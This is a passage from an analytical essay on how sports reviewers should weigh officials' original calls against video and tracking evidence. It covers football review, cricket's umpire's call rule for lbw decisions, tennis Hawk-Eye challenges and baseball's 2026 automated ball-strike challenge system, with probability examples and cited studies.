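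If reviewers are less accurate when they are busy, the league could hire more of them. Until then, reviewers would have reason to defer more in the early games, because a hurried look at the video is weaker evidence against the official's call.

### When the officials are less reliable

The reviewer should defer less if the officials on the field become less accurate, which could happen if the league can't reach a labor deal and might have to use less experienced replacements. In February 2026, Kahler reported that the league's agreement with its officials would expire in May and that the two sides had not agreed on a new one.

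Suppose regular officials get a certain kind of close call right 90 percent of the time and replacements 75 percent. If the league cares only about accuracy, a reviewer should be more than 90 percent sure from the video alone before reversing a regular official, but only more than 75 percent sure before reversing a replacement. Reversals also take time and upset fans, so the league might require the reviewer to be 70 percent sure after taking the official's call into account. The reviewer would then need to be about 95 percent sure from the video alone to reverse a regular official and about 88 percent sure to reverse a replacement. The 70 percent threshold is the same for both because the delay and the fans' reaction don't depend on who made the first call.

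A league could respond to weaker officials in other ways, such as giving coaches more challenges or letting reviewers examine more kinds of calls. These changes would help with mistakes that review currently misses. For example, if replacement officials mostly failed to notice holding, lowering the threshold for reversal would not help unless reviewers were allowed to consider holding.

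## Cricket's umpire's call: deference where the measurement is uncertain

The most disputed reviews in cricket concern whether a ball that hit the batter's leg would have gone on to hit the target behind it. No camera can record this, as it can the events a football reviewer judges, so a computer projects the missing part of the ball's path. If the projection is close, the umpire's original decision stands, under a rule known as *umpire's call*.

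### Leg before wicket

In cricket, a bowler sends a ball, which usually bounces once, toward a batter standing in front of a wicket. The wicket is three upright wooden stumps, 28 inches high and nine inches across in all, with two small pieces of wood called bails on top. If the ball knocks off a bail, the batter is out for the rest of the innings, the team's turn to bat. The *leg before wicket* rule, or lbw, exists to stop batters from protecting the stumps with their padded legs.

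A batter is out lbw if the ball hits his body without touching the bat first and meets three more conditions. The ball must not have bounced outside the line of the stumps on the side where the batter stands. It must have hit him in line with the stumps, although the rule relaxes this condition if he made no genuine attempt to play the ball. It must also have been on course to hit the wicket.

The fielding team appeals, and an umpire answers "out" or "not out" from behind the stumps at the bowler's end, about 20 meters away. In *Television killed the umpiring star*, Kartikeya Date points out that the umpire is judging an event that "never occurred and never will occur". Umpires traditionally gave the batter the benefit of the doubt.

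### How a review works

The International Cricket Council (ICC), which governs the sport, introduced the Decision Review System (DRS) in November 2009. Under the ICC's (2025) playing conditions for the 2025 Women's World Cup, only the batter can challenge an "out", and only the fielding captain can challenge a "not out". They have 15 seconds to do so and may not take advice from anyone off the field.

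A third umpire, who sits away from the field, first checks that the bowler delivered the ball legally, then uses video and sound to check whether the ball touched the bat. If it didn't, a ball-tracking system such as Hawk-Eye reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras and projects it past the batter to the wicket. The system reports where the ball bounced, where it hit the batter, and whether it would have hit the wicket.

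For the bounce, the answer depends only on which side of the line the center of the ball landed, and the umpire's decision carries no weight. The point of impact and the projected path to the wicket each have a middle category, in which the umpire's decision stands. For the wicket, the categories work like this:

| Projected position of the ball | Umpire said "out" | Umpire said "not out" |
|---|---|---|
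| Center of the ball inside the outline of the wicket | Out | Reversed to out |
| Part of the ball hits the wicket, but its center is outside the outline | Out | Not out |
| The whole ball misses the wicket | Reversed to not out | Not out |

If the ball's center is inside the outer edge of the outer stump, the batter is out whatever the umpire said. If the center is outside that edge by less than 36 millimeters, half the width of the ball, the ball still touches the stump and the batter is out only if the umpire said so. Any farther out, the ball misses the stump and the batter is not out whatever the umpire said.

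Under the law, the only question is whether the ball would have hit the wicket. The third umpire reverses an "out" whenever the projection shows a miss, so an "out" effectively receives de novo review on that question, and only a "not out" receives deference.

A "not out" is even harder to overturn when the ball hit the batter far from the stumps. If the distance was at least 300 centimeters, the decision stands even if the ball was projected to hit the middle of the wicket. The same applies between 250 and 300 centimeters if the ball had traveled less than 40 centimeters after bouncing.

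English domestic cricket uses the same band and distance limits, according to the England and Wales Cricket Board's rules, *Decision Review System* (2026). The ICC revised its international playing conditions again in October 2026. The main changes described in *Key changes across formats with new ICC Playing Conditions* (Tripathi, 2026) concern matters such as time-wasting, ball size and fielding.

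### How the band and the penalty have changed

The ICC has narrowed the band several times. At first, the third umpire could reverse a "not out" only if the center of the ball was inside a line down the middle of the outer stump. In 2016 the ICC moved that line to the stump's outer edge. Given the ball and stump dimensions in *The problem with upholding the umpire's call* (Oliver, 2016), a ball touches the wicket if its center passes anywhere within a strip 11.9 inches wide. The change let the third umpire reverse a "not out" across nine inches of that strip instead of 7.5, or 76 percent of it instead of 63.

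In 2021 the ICC kept umpire's call despite criticism from India's captain, Virat Kohli, but raised the top of the zone to the top of the bails, as *Umpire's call upheld as ICC makes DRS tweaks* reported. The zone had previously stopped at the bottom of the bails. In June 2025 the ICC redrew it to follow the actual outline of the stumps and bails.

The penalty for a failed challenge has changed too. Before 2017, a team lost a review if the decision stood on umpire's call, so a captain could be right that the ball was hitting the stumps and still lose the review. Since then the team has kept its review in such cases, according to a summary by the BCCI, India's cricket board. In return, teams in Test matches, which last up to five days, stopped receiving fresh reviews after 80 overs (480 legal deliveries). At the 2025 Women's World Cup each team could make two unsuccessful challenges per innings,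 while most English domestic matches allow one.

The 2017 change lets teams keep their review after some close lbw challenges fail, but not all. *Umpire's Call explained* describes a ball that bounced with just over half of its width outside the line, which allowed the batter, Alex Carey, to overturn an "out" decision. If the umpire had said "not out" and the bowling team had challenged, that team would have lost a review over the same few millimeters.

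### When the umpire's opinion should count

Some deference here can improve accuracy. Suppose tracking errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 millimeters, so about two-thirds of projections fall within 10 millimeters of the true path. An umpire says "not out", and the projection shows the ball clipping the outer stump by 5 millimeters. Based on the tracking alone, there is a 69 percent chance the ball would have hit.

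If the umpire is right about balls this close 80 percent of the time, the Bayesian rule given earlier lowers the chance that the ball would have hit the stumps to 36 percent. The batter should stay in, even though the screen shows the ball hitting the stumps. But if the umpire is right only 55 percent of the time, the chance is still 65 percent, and the third umpire should reverse the decision.

An umpire's average accuracy can't settle which of these cases applies, because many appeals are easy. An umpire who gets 99 percent of 80 easy appeals and 55 percent of 20 close ones right is right 90 percent of the time overall, but hardly better than a coin toss on the close appeals, which are the ones umpire's call is meant for. The ICC has put umpires' error rate across all decisions at 8 percent, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How well do umpires make decisions* (2015). Putting 92 percent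 accuracy into the calculation would reduce the chance that the ball was hitting to 16 percent, which could overstate the case for deferring on close appeals.

Accuracy on close balls is difficult to measure because the batter's leg stopped the ball, so nobody can check where it would have gone. The ICC could measure it by filming deliveries that no batter blocks. It would stop each video at the point where a pad might have been, ask umpires for a decision, and compare that decision with where the ball went. The same deliveries would test the tracking system.

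The umpire and the tracking system may also share errors when a ball bounces just in front of the batter, since both decisions are then based on little of its path after the bounce. If so, the umpire's opinion is weaker evidence just when the projection is least reliable.

### Measurement error or authority?

The ICC has given two reasons for umpire's call: the evidence includes a prediction that may be wrong, and the umpire should keep authority over decisions on the field. Anil Kumble, then head of its cricket committee, said that DRS should correct clear errors while preserving the umpire's role as the decision maker on the field, "bearing in mind the element of prediction involved with the technology".

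Several features of the rule support the measurement explanation. Umpire's call doesn't apply to where the ball bounces, because the system can locate that point without predicting anything. The distance limits remove cases in which the system must project a long way or has seen little of the path after the bounce. Date adds that a faster ball appears in fewer frames of video, so the system can't predict every path equally well. He compares umpire's call to the safety margin that engineers add to a concrete beam to cover what their calculations leave out. In ball tracking, those omissions include differences between stadiums and in video quality.

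The width of the band is harder to explain this way. Oliver quotes the head of Hawk-Eye as putting the system's accuracy at 5 millimeters, "or 10mm in some scenarios". The band is 36 millimeters wide. Treating the larger figure as a standard deviation gives these illustrative results when the umpire has said "not out":

| Projected overlap with the stumps | Chance of hitting, tracking alone | Chance if the umpire is right 80% of the time | Chance if the umpire is right 55% of the time |
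|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 69% | 36% | 65% |
| 10 mm | 84% | 57% | 81% |
| 20 mm | 98% | 91% | 97% |
| 30 mm | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The decision stands in every row. If accuracy were the only concern, the third umpire should start overruling an umpire who is right 80 percent of the time at an overlap of about 8 millimeters, and one who is right 95 percent of the time at about 16 millimeters. A 36-millimeter band would suit the less accurate umpire only if the errors had a standard deviation of about 43 millimeters, more than four times the figure used here. Errors on some deliveries may be that large, but the rule already uses distance to exclude many of the hardest ones.

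The band is also on only one side of the line. If it were meant to allow for measurement error, it would protect an "out" decision too when the projected ball narrowly missed. Suppose the projection shows a miss by 1 millimeter. Based on the tracking alone, there is a 54 percent chance that the ball would have missed. If the umpire who said "out" is right 80 percent of the time, that chance falls to 23 percent, but the third umpire must still reverse the decision.

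In the 2011 World Cup semifinal, the umpire gave the Indian batter Sachin Tendulkar out lbw, but the projection showed the ball narrowly missing the stumps, so he batted on. Date considers the original decision perfectly reasonable.

The distance limits are also one-sided. When the ball hits a batter more than 300 centimeters from the stumps, the rules treat a projected hit as too unreliable to overturn a "not out", but a projected miss is enough to overturn an "out".

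The old custom of favoring the batter could explain this part of the rule, but not umpire's call as a whole. Oliver argues that anyone who wanted to give batters the benefit of the doubt would also reverse an "out" when the ball would only have clipped the stumps, yet under umpire's call that decision stands.

Umpire's call also applies to where the ball hit the batter, which the system doesn't have to predict in the same way. The system may make some error in finding the exact moment of contact when it falls between two frames of video. That error is probably smaller than the error in projecting the ball another two meters, yet the band is half a ball wide in both cases.

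A rule change in 2025 separates authority from evidence more clearly. Suppose an umpire gives a batter out caught, believing the ball touched the bat. A review finds that it touched only the pad, so the third umpire checks for lbw instead. Under the old rule, the third umpire treated the original lbw decision as "not out". Gollapudi (2025), in *Stop clock for Tests, no ball change after use of saliva*, reports that men's international cricket now treats it as "out", so the batter is out if the ball was clipping the stumps. The playing conditions for the 2025 Women's World Cup kept the old default. Neither default is evidence about lbw, because the umpire never judged that question.

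Measurement error can therefore justify deferring to the umpire within a narrow band, probably on both sides of the line. Most of the present band protects the umpire's decision because it came first, and that needs a different justification.

Miller (2024), in *Umpire's call offers vital shade of grey*, defends umpire's call much as Patashnik defends football's standard. He thinks complete reversals are the most frustrating part of video review, and that on a close call the umpire's decision helps prepare everyone for the result. This could justify a slightly wider band. But if an umpire who is right 80 percent of the time says "not out" and the ball is projected to hit by 20 millimeters, there is a 91 percent chance that the decision was wrong. By the earlier formula, upholding it makes sense only if a reversal does at least 83 percent as much harm as a wrong result. Players ask for these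 reviews and then wait for the answer, so it is hard to believe that a reversal upsets them that much.

The figures Date reports suggest that umpires would still have plenty to do if challenged decisions were reviewed de novo, though he also worries that without umpire's call there would be no reason to have expert umpires on the field. Between April 2013 and March 2016, players challenged one in six umpiring decisions in international matches that used DRS, so the umpire's decision was final in the other five. Umpires are also needed at lower levels of the sport that can't afford the technology.

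### The objections of Tendulkar and Warne

In 2020 Tendulkar argued that the batter should be out if the technology shows the ball hitting the stumps, however much of it hits and whatever the umpire decided. He admitted the technology isn't perfect, but said people aren't either. Ben Stokes, the England captain, made much the same argument after his team lost a Test in India in 2024.

The usual reply is that the picture shows an estimate. A projected overlap of 2 millimeters is weak evidence that the ball would have hit, and it may not outweigh the opinion of an umpire with a good view. This answers Tendulkar when the ball barely clips the stumps, but his argument is much stronger when a third of the ball is projected to hit, because the projection would have to be wrong by 24 millimeters for the umpire to be right.

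Miller also replies that counting the faintest touch would greatly enlarge the target. He estimates that batters would be defending about 450 square inches, compared with 252 for the stumps alone. His figure adds the full width of the ball on three sides. The rules measure by the position of the ball's center, which makes the area closer to 350. A bowler who gets the ball past the batter can already hit any part of this larger target.

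Still, a ball that touches the stumps doesn't always dislodge a bail. During a Test in Sydney in the 2021–22 season, an umpire gave Stokes out lbw. The replay showed the ball had missed his pad and clipped a stump without moving the bail, so he was not out. If the ICC wants lbw to require more than a faint touch, it can write that into the law, for example by requiring a quarter of the ball to be hitting the stumps. Umpires and reviewers would then apply the same test, and an "out" on a ball that would barely have touched the stumps would no longer stand.

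Shane Warne, one of cricket's greatest bowlers, objected that the same ball can't be both out and not out. He wanted the third umpire to disregard the original decision once a team asked for a review.

Two identical projections can deserve different results, because the umpires' decisions are also evidence. If a ball has a 69 percent chance of hitting the stumps and the umpire is right 80 percent of the time, a decision of "out" raises that chance to 90 percent, while "not out" lowers it to 36 percent. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore give the batter out in the first case and not out in the second.

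This reply depends on the umpire being good at close calls. If the umpire is right 55 percent of the time, the two figures are 73 and 65 percent, so both batters should be out and Warne's rule gives the right answer. The rule is also right for most of the band, whoever the umpire is, because one umpire's opinion can hardly change the odds at an overlap of 20 or 30 millimeters.

Umpire's call creates two sharp cut-offs, one for each original decision, though its defenders sometimes say it avoids having a batter out or not out because of a millimeter. Miller's examples include both, and England's Zak Crawley was out each time. In one 2024 Test, his dismissal stood because the ball was projected to flick a bail. In the match before, the third umpire had reversed a "not out" because just enough of the ball was hitting leg stump.

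### What the record of challenges shows

Shivakumar (2018), in *What Technology Says About Decision-Making*, analyzed 1,201 challenges from 126 Test matches between 2009 and 2014. The third umpire reversed 310 of the decisions, or about 26 percent. That is higher than the ICC's 8 percent error rate for all decisions because players, like football coaches, choose which decisions to challenge.

About three-quarters of the challenges concerned lbw. In an earlier version of the study, described by Chicago Booth Review, Shivakumar found that the third umpire was 75 to 182 percent more likely to reverse an "out" than a "not out" in these cases, depending on the statistical model. He concluded that umpires' lbw errors had been biased against batters. He also found that home and away teams were equally likely to win a challenge.

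The review rules could produce much of the difference in reversal rates between "out" and "not out" decisions even if umpires had no bias. Suppose players challenge 100 wrong "outs" and 100 wrong "not outs", and in 40 of each the ball passes within half a ball's width of the edge of the stumps. The third umpire reverses all 100 wrong "outs" because the projected ball missed, but 40 of the wrong "not outs" stand on umpire's call. A wrong "out" is then 67 percent more likely to be reversed than a wrong "not out". The umpire's call band was wider during the years Shivakumar studied than it is now, which would have made this effect larger.

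Batters may also choose their lbw challenges better than fielding captains. A batter often knows that the ball touched his bat, which is enough to overturn an "out", while the captain may be far away and relying on an excited bowler.

Slightly later figures show a similar overturn rate. In the ICC data for 2013 to 2016 that Date reports, three in four challenges failed overall, and four in five lbw challenges failed. Players challenged about a quarter of all lbw decisions. At the 2015 World Cup, eight of 57 lbw challenges succeeded (14 percent), compared with 12 of the 27 other challenges (44 percent).

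Date considers this a sign that players gamble on close calls instead of correcting obvious mistakes. Some surely do, but a failed lbw challenge doesn't show that the umpire was right. In many of the failed challenges, the projection may have shown the ball hitting the stumps. To separate gambling from deference, the ICC would have to publish how many challenges failed on umpire's call, and by how many millimeters the ball was projected to hit the stumps in each.

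The right to challenge can also affect the first decision. Oliver imagines the end of a close match between India and Pakistan in which India's last batter has a review left and Pakistan has none. An umpire who is unsure might say "out", expecting the review to correct any mistake. But if the ball is projected to just touch the stumps, the umpire's guess stands under umpire's call and India loses. A first decision maker who relies on review in this way decides less carefully, and the reviewer then defers to the decision as if its maker had been sure.

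### Hiding the error

Choosing a sensible band requires knowing how uncertain each projection is, and in cricket very little of that information is public. In *You Cannot Be Serious!*, a 2008 study of how the public understands Hawk-Eye, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that the system's clean animations hide measurement error and can lead viewers to mistake a reconstruction for a picture of what happened. They wanted broadcasts to show the uncertainty. They also pointed out that judging a close call requires knowing how often errors much larger than the average occur, as well as the average itself.

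According to Date, Hawk-Eye once made a similar proposal, to draw an ellipse around the projected ball showing the likely error, but broadcasters preferred a definitive image. The economist Vani Borooah, whose research on DRS features in the University of Ulster's *Hawk Eye or Human Eye*, also sees an "implicit belief in its infallibility" as one of Hawk-Eye's problems.

The playing conditions also bar the third umpire from giving the on-field umpire any answer "conveying likelihoods or probabilities". This keeps the exchange short, but a ball with a 55 percent chance of hitting the stumps and one with a 99.9 percent chance can both result in "umpire's call".

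If the system reported a probability for each ball, the ICC could set the threshold as a probability. The umpire's call band would then be narrow for a slow ball that the cameras had followed for several meters after the bounce, and wide for a fast one that hit the batter almost immediately. This would also remove the sudden change in the rule at 300 centimeters. *Umpire's Call explained* gives the example of a ball that hit the Australian batter Aaron Finch 290 centimeters from the stumps, where the projection counted in full. If he had been 10 centimeters farther forward, the projection could not have overturned a "not out".

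### Justice or accuracy?

Collins went on to defend a limited role for technology in *The Philosophy of Umpiring and the Introduction of Decision-Aid Technology* (2010). He distinguished the umpire's better view of the game from the umpire's power to decide what counts as having happened. Television replays removed much of the advantage in view, because viewers at home could see what the umpire had missed. Collins argued that officiating should aim at justice rather than exactness, so technology should prevent the injustices that everyone can see and leave the rest to the umpire.

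The philosopher S. Seth Bordner took the opposite side in *Call 'Em as They Are* (2015), arguing that officials' main duty is to get calls right. On this view, accuracy is part of justice, because a bowler whose ball would have hit the stumps has earned a wicket under the rules, and a wrong "not out" takes it away even if no one in the crowd notices.

Bordner has the stronger argument wherever the technology can reliably determine who is right. Collins's position is stronger within a few millimeters of the edge, where the measurement can't be more exact and a competent, impartial umpire's decision is a fair way to settle the matter. But his argument doesn't support a band as wide as cricket's. When a broadcast shows a third of the ball hitting the stumps and the batter stays in, millions of people see what looks like an obvious mistake that the officials refused to correct.

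## Tennis and baseball: binding machine review and its effect on officials

Unlike cricket, which has the umpire's call, tennis and baseball let a machine overrule an official without giving the official's call any weight. When a tennis player challenged a line call, Hawk-Eye's measurement of the ball's position replaced the call, even if the ball had missed the line by a millimeter. Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in North America, adopted a similar arrangement for pitches in 2026.

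In tennis, this is easy to defend on accuracy, because the system only has to measure where the ball landed, not predict where it would have gone. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) gives Hawk-Eye's reported average error as 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of the width of the ball. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 4.5 mm. Before players could challenge calls, officials were right about roughly two-thirds of balls that landed within 20 mm of a line. By the earlier formula, a reviewer designed only for accuracy would let such an official's call stand only when Hawk-Eye put the ball within about 2 mm of the boundary.

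A ball lands that close about once every two matches, and officials' calls on such balls are probably little better than chance. Ignoring their opinion therefore loses almost no accuracy and makes the rule much simpler.

Clay courts were an exception because the ball leaves a mark, which chair umpires had long climbed down to inspect. Lars Graf, a senior official, explained that Hawk-Eye "might not agree with the mark the umpire is pointing at". People find it hard to accept even a very accurate reviewer when everyone can see evidence that seems to contradict it.

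### How tennis officials changed their calls

Professional tennis first used Hawk-Eye review at a tournament in Miami in March 2006. Players had two or three challenges per set and kept a challenge if it succeeded. Up to nine line judges, each responsible for particular lines, called balls in or out, and a chair umpire could overrule them. None of these officials saw Hawk-Eye's reading before making a call.

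Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed at some earlier tournaments where players could not yet challenge calls, so Almog and colleagues could compare officials' accuracy with and without review. They studied 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, 109 without review and 589 with it. The records did not include the officials' original calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. If a player's shot landed out but he still won the point, for example, the officials must have called it in. For calls that Hawk-Eye had reversed, the researchers used records of challenges. They checked their method against video.

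Under review, officials became more willing to call close balls in. Before review, they wrongly called about 25 percent of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line "in", and that share rose by 8.6 percentage points. The share of balls they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 mm inside the line. That fall could easily be due to chance by itself, but wrong "out" calls also fell by 7.7 points for balls 20 to 40 mm inside the line. The change just outside the line differed from the average change in these two inside bands by 14.5 points, which is statistically significant.

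Almog and colleagues favor the explanation that reversing an "out" call causes more trouble than reversing an "in" call. When officials wrongly call a ball in, play continues, and a successful challenge normally gives the challenger the point. When they wrongly call a ball out, they stop the rally. The chair umpire must then judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or have the players replay it. The players may argue about that ruling, so an official who wants to avoid arguments has a reason to call doubtful balls in.

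Among balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8 percent of wrong "in" calls but only 21.6 percent of wrong "out" calls. An official who simply wanted fewer reversals should therefore have called more balls out. Officials instead shifted toward calling balls in, which suggests that they cared more about the consequences of a reversal than about its likelihood.

Officials also adjusted during matches. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, they called more close balls in, and after it reversed an "in" call, they called fewer in. The first response was about 9 percentage points stronger per reversal. This fits the explanation, but players choose which calls to challenge, so the calls before and after a reversal may differ in other ways.

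Tournaments were not randomly assigned to have review, and nearly all the matches without it were played earlier. The data do not identify individual officials, so the researchers could not compare the same official's calls with and without review. Among events that appeared in the data both with and without review, the 14.5-point difference shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. A leading official of the period told the researchers that nobody had instructed officials to call more balls in, and that officials' training and assessment had stayed much the same. This makes some other explanations less likely, though tennis officiating could still have been changing for unrelated reasons.

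Another worry is that officials take less care when they expect a machine to catch their mistakes. The study found no sign of this overall. Within 100 mm of the line, officials made wrong calls 1.1 percentage points less often under review, a difference that could be due to chance. A 2024 version of the study had reported fewer overall errors on close calls, according to *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*. The one clear deterioration was on serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, where the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32 percent.

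### Whether review is worth its cost

Challenges corrected only about 28 percent of officials' wrong calls on balls that landed within 100 mm of a line. Players very rarely ran out of challenges, so they must have either not noticed most of the uncorrected mistakes or chosen not to contest them.

The table shows wrong calls per 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of a line. The last row applies the same correction rates to the mistakes officials made before review was introduced, as if their behavior had not changed.

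| | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| First calls under review | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Still wrong after challenges | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Still wrong, if officials had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |

Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that final decisions were "way better" with Hawk-Eye. The table supports this, with about a third fewer wrong calls. More than a quarter of that improvement came from officials' more accurate first calls.

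A tournament deciding whether to buy the system would need to account for this difference. For each kind of mistake, let *e*₀ be the share of calls that officials get wrong without review and *e*₁ the share they get wrong with it. Let *r* be the fraction of mistakes that review corrects, L the loss from a wrong call that stands, and *k* the cost of putting a wrong call right. The saving per call, before paying for the system, is:

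*e*₀L − *e*₁[(1 − *r*)L + *rk*]

The tournament adds the savings for wrong "in" and wrong "out" calls. If it assumes officials will behave as before, it uses *e*₀ instead of *e*₁.

Almog and colleagues estimated that Hawk-Eye cost about $50,000 per court for a week in 2007, during which officials would make about 625 calls within 100 mm of a line. Suppose that correcting a call costs nothing and each wrong call left standing does $2,000 of harm. A tournament that assumes review won't change how officials make calls expects to save about $46,000, so it rejects the system. If it uses the officials' actual error rates under review, it expects to save about $61,000 and buys the system.

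Ignoring how officials respond to review can also lead a tournament to buy a system that isn't worth its price. Suppose a wrong "in" call does $4,000 of harm and a wrong "out" call only $400. The tournament expects the system to save about $52,000, so it buys it. But review leads officials to make more wrong "in" calls, so the system actually saves about $46,000, which is less than it costs.

The dollar values of mistakes are invented for illustration, and the error rates aren't adjusted for differences between the tournaments. The calculation still shows why testing a reviewer on old decisions can lead to the wrong choice about whether to adopt it. A deferential standard would change *r* in this formula and might also change *e*₁.

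### Baseball's definition of a strike

When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike if any part of the ball passed through the *strike zone*, an invisible area over the plate. Otherwise the umpire calls it a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

In the 2026 system, the pitcher, catcher or batter can challenge a call immediately. Cameras track the pitch, and the scoreboard shows whether it touched the zone. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team with none left at the start of an extra inning receives another. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) notes that the system seems to have no margin of error, so the smallest measurable miss reverses a called strike.

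The machine's strike zone is a flat rectangle over the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide, running from 27 to 53.5 percent of the batter's height. For a six-foot batter, that is about 19 to 39 inches above the ground. The traditional rulebook instead describes a three-dimensional block above the plate, with a top and bottom that depend on how the batter stands.

Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, interviewed seven league executives about how MLB arrived at this shape over seven years of trials. In 2019 the league tried a three-dimensional zone like the rulebook's. Some steeply dropping curveballs clipped the zone and counted as strikes, although umpires almost always called them balls. Players were uncomfortable with the results. The league asked umpires which pitches they would never call strikes, then switched to a flat zone and moved it back to the middle of the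 plate. It also tried basing the top and bottom on the batter's stance, but could not measure this reliably enough. It chose the final percentages partly to keep the balance between pitchers and batters, after watching how different settings affected strikeouts and walks.

MLB therefore gave umpires' habits considerable weight when it defined a strike, but gives an individual umpire's call no weight during a challenge. Other organizations could do the same. If experienced decision makers consistently depart from a written rule, they may know something the people who wrote it missed, and that is a reason to change the rule, whereas a mistaken call on one pitch is not.

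A weakness of this division is that the machine's errors are hard to discuss once its zone has become the working definition of a strike. Wang and colleagues found that fans trusted the system largely because of a ten-second animation shown after each challenge. One fan believed the system was 99 percent accurate, although MLB had published no official performance figures. As in cricket, outsiders know too little about the system's errors to tell whether considering the umpire's opinion would improve decisions on the closest pitches.

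### Why baseball kept its umpires

MLB could have let the machine call every pitch. It tested this in the minor leagues, where umpires heard the machine's call through an earpiece, and South Korea's top league has done it since 2024. That year, MLB asked players, coaches and fans which system they preferred.

| | Challenges | Umpires only | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players and coaches | 54% | 38% | 8% |
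| Fans | 47% | 30% | 23% |

Wang and colleagues identify preserving gamesmanship as the main reason for choosing challenges over full automation. Catchers practice *framing*, receiving a pitch with small movements that make it look more like a strike. Framing would be useless if a machine made every call. Challenges also add a new skill, because players must decide when the umpire is probably wrong and whether the call matters enough to contest. Umpires' views are less clear, though league executives said some umpires would prefer full automation.

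These are reasons to value a game in which people sometimes make mistakes. They don't show that umpires' calls are good evidence, and they would make little sense in a court, where nobody wants lawyers to benefit from misleading the judge. *The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System* (2025) argues that the league's duty to be fair requires full automation, because challenges correct only a minority of mistakes. It also predicts that the umpires' union will oppose full automation.

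The fairness argument depends on what the players have agreed to compete at. If framing is a legitimate skill, a batter who strikes out on a well-framed pitch has lost fairly under the customs of the game. But under the challenge system, he can tap his helmet and have the strikeout reversed. The league seems to regard the call as a mistake worth correcting, though not every time.

### What limited challenges leave uncorrected

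Limits on challenges keep the game moving and discourage players from contesting every unfavorable call. In both sports, a successful challenge doesn't count against the limit. This comes close to the deterrent Shavell wanted for appeals, which would discourage only weak cases, but players don't know for certain whether their own case is weak.

Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, worked out when a baseball player should take the risk. Let *q* be the probability that the machine will reverse the call, G the number of runs the team can expect to gain from a reversal, and C the number it can expect to lose later by having one challenge fewer. The player should challenge when *q*G is larger than (1 − *q*)C, or equivalently when:

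*q* > C / (G + C)

Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* gives an example in which a reversal worth 0.3 runs justifies a challenge if the player is at least 40 percent sure. This implies that losing the challenge is equivalent to losing 0.2 runs.

Two calls from the first innings of 2026 games show how the stakes affect how sure a player should be before challenging. Starling Marte took a called third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base. A reversal would have loaded the bases and was worth 0.782 runs. If a lost challenge sets his team back 0.2 runs, he needed to be only 20 percent sure that the umpire was wrong. He didn't challenge, though the pitch was outside the zone. Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged the first pitch of his turn at bat, with nobody on base. That reversal was worth 0.032 runs, so he should have been 86 percent sure before challenging.

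A limit on challenges therefore leads players to ignore many mistakes they notice. This is sensible if the purpose is to correct the calls that most affect the score. It would work badly if every affected person had an equal claim to a correct decision, since one person's small grievance would be ignored to save a challenge for someone else's larger one.

Players could still use their challenges better. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues built a strategy from games in the first half of the 2026 season and tested it on 983 later games. By their estimate, it would have recovered 0.536 runs per game for the two teams together, compared with the 0.452 that players recovered. The strategy would have meant more challenges and a lower success rate, so a high success rate can be a sign that players are too cautious.

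In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Kichang Lee and colleagues examined 8,447 challenges from 1,974 games up to late August 2026. The machine reversed 4,525 calls, or 53.6 percent of those challenged, which is about 2.3 per game. Umpires made about 146 calls per game that players could challenge, according to the data in *Challenge or Pass?* If they got 6 percent of these wrong, in line with their accuracy in 2025, they made about nine mistakes per game, and challenges corrected roughly a quarter of them. In an earlier trial, challenges corrected about 20 percent of wrong calls, according to *The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System*.

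Many uncorrected mistakes were not especially close. When a call was wrong by one to three inches and the team still had a challenge, batters challenged 19 to 30 percent of the time, while pitchers and catchers challenged 31 to 65 percent of the time. Catchers probably have the best view of where the ball crossed the plate. Monthly figures up to mid-June in Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) imply that catchers won about 59 percent of their challenges and batters about 47 percent.

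Lee and colleagues also estimated the chance of a reversal in two ways, from the pitch's exact location and from the information players had at the time. Players' decisions followed the second estimate much more closely. Having only one challenge left made little difference to their decisions. Players seem to miss many opportunities because they can't tell that the call is wrong, rather than because they are saving challenges. A larger allowance would do little to prevent those mistakes.

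However, Razzball, a fantasy baseball site, calculated that about five more wrong calls per hundred go against a team once it has no challenges left. The increase was almost the same for batters and pitchers because they share one supply of challenges. A batter who wastes a challenge in the second inning can thus prevent a pitcher from correcting a much worse call in the eighth.

### How baseball umpires responded

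Lee and colleagues compared umpires' calls from 2026 with those from the previous eleven seasons, about 4.1 million in all. They measured pitch locations against the same zone in every season and estimated where umpires drew the boundary, the point at which a pitch was equally likely to be called a ball or a strike. They separately estimated how sharp the boundary was, or how quickly calls changed from balls to strikes as pitches moved across it.

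In 2026 umpires moved the boundary of their strike zone closer to the machine's, by more than the earlier trend predicted, but the sharpness of that boundary stayed close to its trend. As in tennis, officials seem to have changed how they decided doubtful cases without becoming much better at seeing where the ball went.

For the most common type of fastball, umpires called strikes on 25 percent of pitches just outside the strike zone, down from an average of 42 percent in earlier seasons. They called balls on about 15 percent of pitches just inside it, the same as before. For changeups, which are slower pitches that resemble fastballs, the rate of incorrect strike calls fell by half, but the rate of incorrect ball calls rose from 13 to 18 percent.

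The league introduced its new strike zone and challenges at the same time, so it is difficult to tell why umpires moved the boundary of the zone they called. They may have feared reversal, or they may have been following the new definition of a strike. Lee and colleagues adjusted for differences between the official zones, but no adjustment can fully separate the effects of two changes that reached every umpire on the same day.

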